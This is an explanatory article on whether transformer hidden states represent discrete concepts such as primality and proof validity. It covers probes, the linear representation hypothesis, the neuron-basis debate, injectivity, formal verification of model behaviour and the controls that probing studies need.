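# Whether transformer hidden states represent discrete concepts

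## Hidden states and discrete concepts

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, using arithmetic on lists of real numbers. Real numbers vary continuously, but many of the questions people ask these models are about discrete properties, such as whether a whole number is prime or a formal proof is valid. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, want to know whether the numbers inside a model ever represent such discrete properties.

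### From text to scores

The tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, a rare word several, and a long number may be one token or many depending on the model. A table called the embedding matrix holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A vector here is an ordered list of real numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text and revises it layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write it as **h** with one index for the layer and another for the position in the text. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 hidden states.

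Each layer revises the hidden states in two steps. The first, *attention*, carries information between positions. The layer multiplies every hidden state by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. For each position, it takes the dot product (multiply entry by entry, then sum) of that position's query with its own key and every earlier key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer averages the corresponding values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the position's hidden state. The state at the end of "Is 91 prime?" can therefore depend on the digits a few tokens earlier.

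The *feed-forward* step, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the hidden state, puts each through a nonlinear function, then combines the results into another vector and adds it to the state. The units that produce these numbers are called *neurons*. Both steps add to the state and never overwrite it, so researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*.

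After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final state at the last position into one number, called a *logit*, for each vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program picks a token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, gives the shapes of all these matrices. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant number is the *logit margin*, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. Apart from some rescaling, each logit is the dot product of the final state with a fixed vector for that token, so the margin is also a dot product with a fixed vector.

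### Concepts with exact boundaries

A *discrete concept* is a function from a set of inputs to a finite set of values. Primality assigns each whole number one of two values, and the remainder on division by 7 assigns it one of seven. Every input gets exactly one value, so a number cannot be partly prime.

A whole number *n* is prime if it is greater than 1 and has no divisor from 2 up to √*n*. Larger divisors don't need to be checked, because two factors both larger than √*n* would multiply to more than *n*. The number 97 is prime because no whole number from 2 to 9 divides it. The number 91, which differs from 97 by one digit, is not prime because it equals 7 × 13.

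A formal proof is a finite list of lines in a language with a fixed grammar. It is valid if every line is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. For example, "B" follows from the premises "if A then B" and "A" by modus ponens, the rule that permits the step from "if X then Y" and "X" to "Y". If the second premise were "C" instead, "B" would not follow, and a single line that doesn't follow makes the whole proof invalid, however long it is.

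A proof assistant such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, can settle exactly whether the proof is valid. Most proofs that mathematicians write are not formal in this way. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, point out that textbook proofs have no fixed set of logical rules and that even rigorous ones leave out much logical detail. The line between valid and invalid is equally sharp for a textbook proof only once someone has decided how to fill in the missing steps.

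### How a continuous state gives a yes or no

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, **h** = (*h*₁, *h*₂). A simple way to classify them is to compute a score **w** · **h** + *b*, where **w** is a fixed vector of weights and *b* is a fixed number, and answer "prime" if the score is above zero. If **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the score is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1. The states that score exactly zero form a straight line, which is the boundary between the two answers.

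| Hidden state | Score | Verdict | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | prime | 0.67 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −1.4 | not prime | 0.63 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0.1 | prime | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | −0.1 | not prime | 0.04 |

A state's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of **w**, which is √5 here. The first two states can move half a unit in any direction without changing their classification. The last two differ by only 0.1 in one entry but fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

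So the size of the gap between the classes matters more than whether a boundary separates them. If every state for a prime lies at least a distance *g* on one side of the boundary, and every state for a non-prime lies at least *g* on the other, then a disturbance smaller than *g* can't change how any state is classified. If the gap is tiny, a rounding error or a harmless change of wording could change the classification.

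A model with continuous hidden states can still classify whole numbers exactly. The score must cross zero somewhere on any path from the state for 96 to the state for 97, but there is no whole number between 96 and 97, so no input has to land at the crossing. Exact classification becomes harder as the range of numbers grows, because more states must fit on each side of the crossing and nothing guarantees that the two sides stay separated. If two inputs with different answers produce the same state, no method of reading that state can tell them apart.

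A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from hidden states while the model stays fixed. The simplest probe consists of such a **w** and *b*. Wang and colleagues subtract the average state, then apply a weight matrix, an offset and softmax; with two classes, this is equivalent to comparing one score with one threshold. The logit margin has the same form, but its weights were set by the model's own training, whereas the experimenter fits the probe's **w**. A probe can therefore succeed by using information that plays no part in the model's answer.

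### Three senses of "approximates"

The claim that a hidden state approximates primality could mean that a reading of the state gave the right answer on the tested inputs, that the reading is right for every input in a stated range, or that the model reaches the answer by applying the rule that defines primality.

A rule can match a concept on every tested case and still differ from it elsewhere. Suppose a rule calls a number prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if it is greater than 1 and not divisible by any of those three. From 1 to 100, its only mistakes are 49, 77 and 91. A test on 20 numbers drawn at random from that range has about an even chance of including none of them, in which case the rule would score 100%.

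With 7 added to the list of divisors, the rule is correct for every number up to 120 but fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. A stored list of the 30 primes up to 120 would give the same answers over that range without dividing anything. Neither method applies the definition of a prime, which has no upper limit and determines how far to search for each *n*.

Whether two systems use the same rule is harder to determine, because different rules can compute the same function. For example, a number *n* above 1 is also prime exactly when *n* divides (*n* − 1)! + 1, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. A model that used this test would always be right without ever searching for a divisor. A claim about which rule a model uses therefore has to name the rule and the intermediate results it needs, such as the remainder on division by 7 in trial division, so that researchers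 can look for those results in the hidden states. A network could also use the right rule and still give wrong answers, for instance if small numerical errors in its trial division led to mistakes on large inputs. Asperti and colleagues raise the same issue for proofs, asking whether models internally keep and update something comparable to a proof state (the list of goals still open, with their assumptions) or only imitate one through surface statistical patterns.

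### Where a concept might sit

A model could represent a concept in several ways. The simplest is a single neuron that is active exactly when the concept applies. The concept could also correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states, like **w** in the example, to which many neurons contribute, or to a curved set in that space. Interpretability researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week on a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. Remainders on division by 7 wrap around in the same way, so a model might plausibly represent them on a ring too.

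The *linear representation hypothesis* proposes that models represent concepts as directions. A hidden state is then roughly a sum *x*₁**W**₁ + *x*₂**W**₂ + …, where each **W** is the direction for one concept and each *x* is how strongly that concept is present. This formula combines two claims, that every concept is one-dimensional and that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Anthropic's notes separate the two and treat the second as the important one. Linearity here means that the model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors (composition as addition), and that it lengthens a concept's vector when the concept is more strongly present or the model is more confident that it is present (intensity as scaling). Concepts arranged in a ring, such as the days of the week, can meet both conditions, and a probe for a single day will still find a direction.

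Scaling a feature by intensity is awkward for a discrete concept such as primality, because a number is either prime or not. According to a footnote in the notes, some features may be binary, with values of only 0 and 1, although representing a binary feature by its probability would make it continuous again. An intermediate value for "prime" in a hidden state may therefore reflect confidence that a number is prime rather than primality itself.

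*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) challenges both conditions using steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states during a run to change the output. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks depending only on the vector's length, which contradicts intensity as scaling. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which contradicts composition as addition. An obvious objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation, and the model may never produce anything like them on ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call the usual ways of finding directions more natural. Hewitt grants that some directions may still behave linearly. But the experiments mean that researchers cannot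 assume linearity for a concept such as primality and have to test for it, at several lengths and in combination with other vectors.

### The dispute over single neurons

For some years, the standard view was that single neurons are the wrong units for finding concepts. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons give as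 sparse a description of a model's computation as these autoencoders do.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field had misread its own founding examples. With ordinary improvements to the architecture of Inception v1, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classified about 90% of "neuron poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) as having one main function, about 7% as having two related functions, and 2 to 4% as not yet understood. In Cammarata's view, much of what had looked like random mixing was neurons coming to detect related things. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata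 calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

The reception was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because researchers can label individual neurons without knowing what thousands of them compute together.

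Measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, or "experts". The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss across 23 open models and found a less favourable trend. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This result concerns only sparsity, and a test of the 90% figure is still to come.

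*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution is a direction. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in seemingly unrelated contexts, for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Facts were still distributed across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even if most of them represented something related to the fact.

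The hidden state itself is still hard to read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects no superposition among the neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs much more compression. Many concepts may well share the same few thousand entries there.

Whether a neuron tracks a concept's exact boundaries is a separate question. The neurons in this dispute detect things like cars, names and turns of phrase, and the tests are correspondingly loose. Using a written description of a neuron, Tigges and colleagues could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Anthropic's notes define two stricter measures. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when a detector fires, and sensitivity is the chance that the detector fires when the concept is present.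 A detector for primality would need 100% on both. A neuron that is active on any passage about prime numbers would get a clean label in an audit like Cammarata's, but it might respond the same way to 91 and 97, even though only 97 is prime.

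## What consistency, compositionality and verifiability would require

Consistency, compositionality and verifiability each need a definition under which some observation could show that a model's representation of a concept lacks that property.

### Consistency

Let P(*s*) be the number between 0 and 1 that a probe computes from a model's hidden state for a statement *s*, where 1 means "true". P should be the same for statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances, such as "97 is prime" and "97 has exactly two divisors".

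The readings should also obey the laws of logic. Exactly one of *s* and "not *s*" is true, so P(*s*) + P(not *s*) = 1. Whenever "*s* and *t*" is true, both *s* and *t* are true, so P(*s* and *t*) can be at most the smaller of P(*s*) and P(*t*). Suppose a probe reads 0.9 for "97 is prime", 0.8 for "89 is prime" and 0.85 for "97 and 89 are both prime". Each reading is plausible alone, but together they break the second law because 0.85 is greater than 0.8. Researchers can find such violations without knowing which statements are true.

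Lastly, one reading should work across subject areas. A probe fitted to statements about cities should also sort statements about numbers. If researchers have to refit it or reverse its sign for each new subject, they have found several readings rather than one.

### Four standards for belief

Similar conditions appear in philosophical work on whether language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation is accurate if its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires the readings to stay consistent when a sentence is reworded, to follow the laws of logic, and to come from a probe that also works on combinations such as "*s* and *t*". Uniformity requires the representation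 to be consistent across subject areas. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. If researchers pushed the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found truth. Researchers can only score a probe on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists, and the probe could have found any of these instead. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests, adding negated sentences cut the accuracy of one set of probes from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

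This problem is smaller in mathematics. A short program can label any number as prime or not, including numbers that nobody has ever written about, so researchers can choose cases where primality and its likely substitutes differ, though they still have to think of the substitutes.

Coherence alone is not enough either, because wrong readings can also be coherent. Suppose a probe treats "prime" as "odd". It reads 1 for "91 is prime", 0 for "91 is not prime" and 1 for "91 and 97 are both prime". It obeys both the negation and conjunction laws but is wrong about 91, which is odd but not prime. Herrmann and Levinstein give the more general example of a reading that matches what is true in some other possible world. The laws do exclude some wrong readings. A probe that swapped true and false would pass the negation law but fail the conjunction law. For a true *s* and a false *t*, it would read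 1 for "*s* and *t*" but 0 for *s*.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. That is reasonable for beliefs but too lenient for exact concepts. If a reading is wrong on 1% of proof steps and the errors are independent, it gets every step of a 100-step proof right only 37% of the time.

### Why the usual definition of compositionality is nearly empty

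According to the usual definition, the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Write ⟦E⟧ for the vector that represents an expression E with parts E₁, …, Eₙ. The definition becomes

⟦E⟧ = *f*(⟦E₁⟧, …, ⟦Eₙ⟧),

with one function *f* for each way of combining parts, such as joining two statements with "and".

This sounds demanding, but almost anything satisfies it. Suppose a program assigns every English statement its own random vector and stores the results in a table. The vectors have nothing to do with meaning, yet a suitable *f* exists:

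1. No two statements share a vector, so ⟦*s*⟧ and ⟦*t*⟧ identify *s* and *t*.
2. Joining *s* and *t* with "and" gives the statement "*s* and *t*".
3. The table contains a vector for that statement.
4. Let *f* be the procedure that looks up the two parts, joins them and looks up the result. Then ⟦*s* and *t*⟧ = *f*(⟦*s*⟧, ⟦*t*⟧) for every *s* and *t*.

The equation can fail only if two different parts have the same vector and swapping one for the other changes the vector of the whole. An *injective* encoding gives different inputs different vectors, so it has no such parts.

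*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2026) proves that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that, with probability 1, no two different prompts produce the same final hidden state at the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth (real-analytic) components, and random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density. It holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

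The proof uses the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states, which is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights fall in that set with probability zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once. It also holds after training, because a gradient step almost never maps a region of weight space with positive volume to one with zero volume.

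Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The theorem doesn't cover rounding, but models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits showed no collisions either.

Because of injectivity, two wordings of the same question almost surely produce different hidden states, so researchers can require equal readings but not equal states. Injectivity also means that the state for "Is 91 prime?" determines the whole prompt, so some function of the state gives the right answer by recovering the digits and doing trial division. The existence of a correct reading is therefore no evidence that the model has worked out whether 91 is prime. The injectivity theorem also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between states, so it doesn't provide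 the gap that a robust classification needs.

### Restrictions that restore content

The definition can again rule out some representations if *f* must be simple and researchers must learn it from some combinations and test it on others. For example, 100 adjectives and 100 nouns make 10,000 two-word phrases, so a table of all the phrases needs 10,000 vectors. If the vector for a phrase is the adjective's vector plus the noun's, 200 vectors are enough, and adding them predicts the vector for every phrase left out of the fitting. These predictions would fail if the phrase vectors were random.

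Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. One of their datasets has 2,458 sentences labelled with 90 combinations of concepts such as location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the sentence vectors for each combination, left one combination out, and used the rest to fit a vector for each concept. They added the concept vectors for the missing combination to predict its average, and checked whether the prediction was closer to the right average than to any other. Additive structure grew stronger during training and in deeper layers, before declining at the top layer. Averaging makes this a lenient test because it removes differences between sentences with the same combination of concepts.

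Addition is also too simple for much of language. Guo and colleagues point to "hot dog" and "give up", whose meanings are not the sum of their parts. Addition also ignores order, so "7 divides 91" and "91 divides 7" would get the same vector. Tensor product representations avoid this by marking each element's position.

The right *f* depends on the concept. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests models on whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, so a rule that works for "red" gives wrong answers for "small". In four model families, linear probes predicted such inferences from the hidden states better than chance. The models' own answers were much less stable. On one dataset, LLaMA-2 7B had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 78 before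 instruction tuning and 18 after. Dhar and colleagues note that their probes don't show whether the models use the information. Above-chance probing also isn't strong evidence that one simple *f* produces the states.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, make "simple" precise using Kolmogorov complexity. K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and K(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*. Let Z be a model's vectors for many inputs. The researchers assume that the shortest program for Z describes each vector by a string of discrete symbols, turns the strings into vectors with a function *f*, and corrects the remaining errors. If W is the set of strings, the compositionality of Z is

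C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The denominator is the number of bits needed to describe *f* and the corrections. The numerator is that number plus the bits needed to describe the strings. Suppose the strings take 10,000 bits and there are no errors to correct. If *f* takes 2,000 bits, C is 12,000 / 2,000 = 6. If *f* is a lookup table of a million bits, C is about 1.01. The random table from the triviality argument therefore has a C close to the minimum.

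No algorithm can compute K exactly, so researchers have to estimate it with practical compression methods. C(Z) is also hard to use as a test for particular concepts, because the strings are whatever compresses the vectors best and may have nothing to do with divisors or premises. Elmoznino and colleagues also define a version in which the researcher fixes W in advance. This version suits the question better, because W can then consist of the logical parts of a statement.

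### Four kinds of check

A reading is verifiable if a finite procedure can show whether it matches the concept over a stated range of inputs. Researchers use several kinds of check, and some do not meet this standard.

A *test sample* can refute a reading but can't prove it. If a reading is right on all 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below about 0.1%, but it could still be wrong on any new input. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 220 long additions and multiplications. The model got 217 right, and the three wrong answers looked no different in form from the right ones.

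An exhaustive check settles the question for a bounded range of inputs. A million runs would cover every number from 1 to 1,000,000. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that only sees inputs and outputs may have to try every one. They propose approximating the model by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that is easier to analyse. But their construction covers only a one-layer transformer, and it begins by running the model on every pair of strings up to a chosen length, so the number of runs still grows exponentially.

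A proof about a model's weights can cover many inputs without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, largely ignoring order. They used this to write shorter proofs that the models reach a minimum accuracy.

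| Proof | Proven accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check attention and copying separately, on sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, but the proven figure falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever it doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to larger proofs, since small unexplained errors in different components could add up in the worst way.

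*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies proof to *circuits*, the subsets of a network's components thought to produce a behaviour. They require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the network, feed both the same input and run a program that bounds the difference over the whole region. They also certify circuits against a continuous range of values for the components outside them. The experiments used vision models, and an image is still valid after a pixel changes slightly. There is no text between "96" and "97", so a guarantee about small changes would be less useful for a number concept.

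For language models, *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error from replacing a transformer's blocks with simplified copies. Each later block can multiply the error εᵢ from block *i* by up to its Lipschitz constant, the most that block can magnify a difference. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem. But the εᵢ are measured on test prompts and the global Lipschitz constants are partly assumed, so the bound for a real model is conditional on both. The bound can also become too loose to be useful in deep models. If each of 32 blocks magnified differences by 1.5, an error in the first could grow nearly 290,000-fold.

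Verification also has limits in principle. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input. For encoders as theorists usually define them, no algorithm can decide this in every case. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of them quickly. These results apply to methods that must work for all encoders, and they don't rule out proofs about a particular model. Still, according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), current guarantees for large language models cover filters around the model, statistical behaviour, test results or records of actions, but not the worst case of the model's own computation.

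An *outside check of the output* does not examine the model's internals. If a model answers that 91 is not prime because 91 = 7 × 13, anyone can confirm this by multiplying. Proof assistants similarly check formal proofs. These checks establish that the answer is correct, but they provide no evidence about the hidden states, because a lucky guess would also pass.

### Does verification need finitely many concepts?

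*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) argues that verifiable inference requires a finite set of concepts. The argument starts from a theorem about machines with *n* internal states. Each input symbol acts as a function that sends every state to some state. There are only *nⁿ* such functions, so the machine can distinguish at most *nⁿ* kinds of symbol. For example, a light switch has two states, so there are 2² = 4 things that an action can do to it: leave it alone, flip it, turn it on or turn it off. Actions with the same effect count as the same kind.

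Coppola then reasons that an output's correctness is well defined only if there is a finite verifier. A finite verifier can distinguish only finitely many concepts, so verifiable inference needs a finite concept space. An ordinary language model has no such verifier, so Coppola concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether its outputs are correct.

The theorem is true, and Lean has checked it. But the argument treats "finite verifier" as if it meant "verifier with a fixed number of states", and a procedure can be finite without that. Trial division, for example, takes a few lines of code and can decide whether any whole number is prime, given enough memory. The memory it needs grows with the number being tested, so there is no limit to how many states the same program can be in. No machine with a fixed number of states can recognise the primes among all whole numbers written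 in decimal. Coppola acknowledges that Turing machines, which have unlimited memory, escape the bound, and this is enough to defeat the general claim.

Every real computer has finite memory, but this supports only a version of the claim that rules out very little. A computer with 100 bits of memory has over 10³⁰ states, and *nⁿ* is far larger. Its owner can also add memory without changing the program.

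The conclusion about correctness has a separate problem. The number 91 equals 7 × 13 whether or not anyone has attached a verifier to the model asked about it. Without a verifier, people may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct, but the question is still meaningful.

A better version of the idea has a finite number of cases at each step but an infinite number of possible inputs. Mohsenvand trained a small add-on to the vision-language model Qwen3.5-0.8B to do arithmetic on an external sheet. At each step the model receives only three cells and outputs a digit, a carry or borrow where needed, and the next operation. Ordinary code writes down the result and moves to the next cells. For addition, two cells each hold a digit or a blank, and there may be a carry, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. All the operations together have 2,446 cases.

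Mohsenvand proved in Lean that if the model is right on every case that can arise, it is right on inputs of any length. The model was right on all 2,446 cases. The smallest logit margin was 3.02, so the answers would stay the same if each logit changed by less than 1.51. The proof relies on the surrounding code presenting the right cells, which Mohsenvand did not formalise.

The restriction to three cells is essential, because if the model can also read its earlier steps, as it does when it reasons in text, no finite set of tests is enough in general. For any such set, Mohsenvand constructs a model that passes every test but fails on a longer run, because one attention head adds an error that grows with the length of the text. Testing alone therefore can't rule out such a head, though the construction doesn't show that real models contain one.

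The Sketchpad guarantee concerns the model and the sheet together. Each step handles only one column, so no single hidden state has to represent the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers. *Attention at Absolute Zero*, also from 2026, comes closer to a guarantee about a learned concept. Mohsenvand trained an attention layer, placed beside a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer makes hard yes-or-no comparisons and carries no continuous values from one round to the next, so a finite table describes its behaviour completely. Two finite checks on the weights proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task were correct for family descriptions without cycles, whatever their size, and Lean confirmed nine of these proofs. The proofs take as given what the language model extracts from each sentence, so the language model's hidden states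 remain unverified.

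## What probes, interventions and counterexamples can show

Proofs about weights have mostly covered small networks, so the evidence about large language models comes mainly from experiments. Researchers fit probes to hidden states, change hidden states while the model runs, or build inputs on which using a concept and using its likely shortcuts would give different outputs. These tests support different conclusions, and a model can pass one and fail another.

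### Fitting a probe

A researcher who wanted to probe for primality would take these steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand prompts such as "Is 91 prime?" and save the hidden state at one layer and position, often the last token.
2. Label each state with a program that does trial division.
3. Set some prompts aside and fit **w** and *b* to the rest by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable.
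4. Compute scores for the prompts set aside and compare them with the labels.

The choice of test prompts affects what a probe's accuracy can show. With a random split, "Is 91 prime?" may land in the training set and "Is 91 a prime number?" in the test set, so the probe can succeed by memorizing the label for 91. Holding out every prompt about a given number prevents this, and holding out whole ranges of numbers or whole forms of argument is stricter. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models on short stories, leaves entire types of scenario out of the training set for the same reason.

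The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two primes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-primes score 0.6 and 0.1. The prime scores higher in three of the four prime/non-prime pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on order, a probe can have a perfect AUROC on three-digit numbers and on four-digit numbers, yet need a different threshold for each.

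A high score means little without something to compare it with. Four controls are common:

- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher fits the same probe to randomly reordered training labels. If it still beats chance on the test set, something is wrong with the procedure.
- **A text-only baseline.** The researcher fits the same kind of classifier to the words of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual version, called TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts.
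- **A model with random weights.** Even an untrained transformer almost surely gives different prompts different states, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, so a probe may find something there too. Only the excess over this control can be due to training.
- **The model's own answers.** These show whether the information that the probe reads also reaches the output.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much controls can change the interpretation of a probe's accuracy. Its best probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Chance was 10% and shuffled labels gave 10.6%, so the procedure was sound. But a baseline using only the text's word counts reached 54.6%, so the hidden states added only nine points. Primality can also be partly predicted from the text alone. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a classifier given only the last digit can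 correctly reject 60% of larger numbers.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. Linear probes could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones, and so could a classifier that used only short word sequences. The models' own answers separated the two poorly and often ranked them in reverse. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain a reversed ranking, because it would shift every score in the same direction without changing the order.

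If a probe passes all the controls, researchers can conclude that a simple function of the hidden state predicts the concept on inputs like those tested. If it fails, they can conclude only that this type of probe didn't find the concept with this much data.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

A perfect AUROC doesn't identify what a score measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two scores, T and T + *a*N. T is the target concept and N is a nuisance attribute that may go along with T in the data. Both are 0 or 1, and *a* is between 0 and 1. Suppose T is whether a restaurant review praises the service, N is whether it praises the food, and *a* is 0.8. The second score is then 0 or 0.8 for reviews that don't praise the service and 1 or 1.8 for reviews that do. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUROC for T, although the second also depends on whether the review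 praises the food.

| Review praises | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service and food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| service only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| food only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1 and every other review gets at most 0.8, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food moves the second score by 0.8, almost as much as changing the opinion of the service would. The gap between the classes is also 0.2 instead of 1, so a small disturbance can change the classification.

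Klein measured this dependence in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts in which target and nuisance agreed in 50, 70 or 90% of cases, and compared 70 standard probes that differed in layer and fitting method for each setting and model. The test texts came with edits meant to change only the nuisance, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Klein divided the average change in score after these edits by the average score gap between the two target classes. For the score T + *a*N, this ratio is exactly *a*.

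The table gives the ratio for probes trained at 90% agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe in their setting.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| negative product review | negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
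| negative product review | first person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

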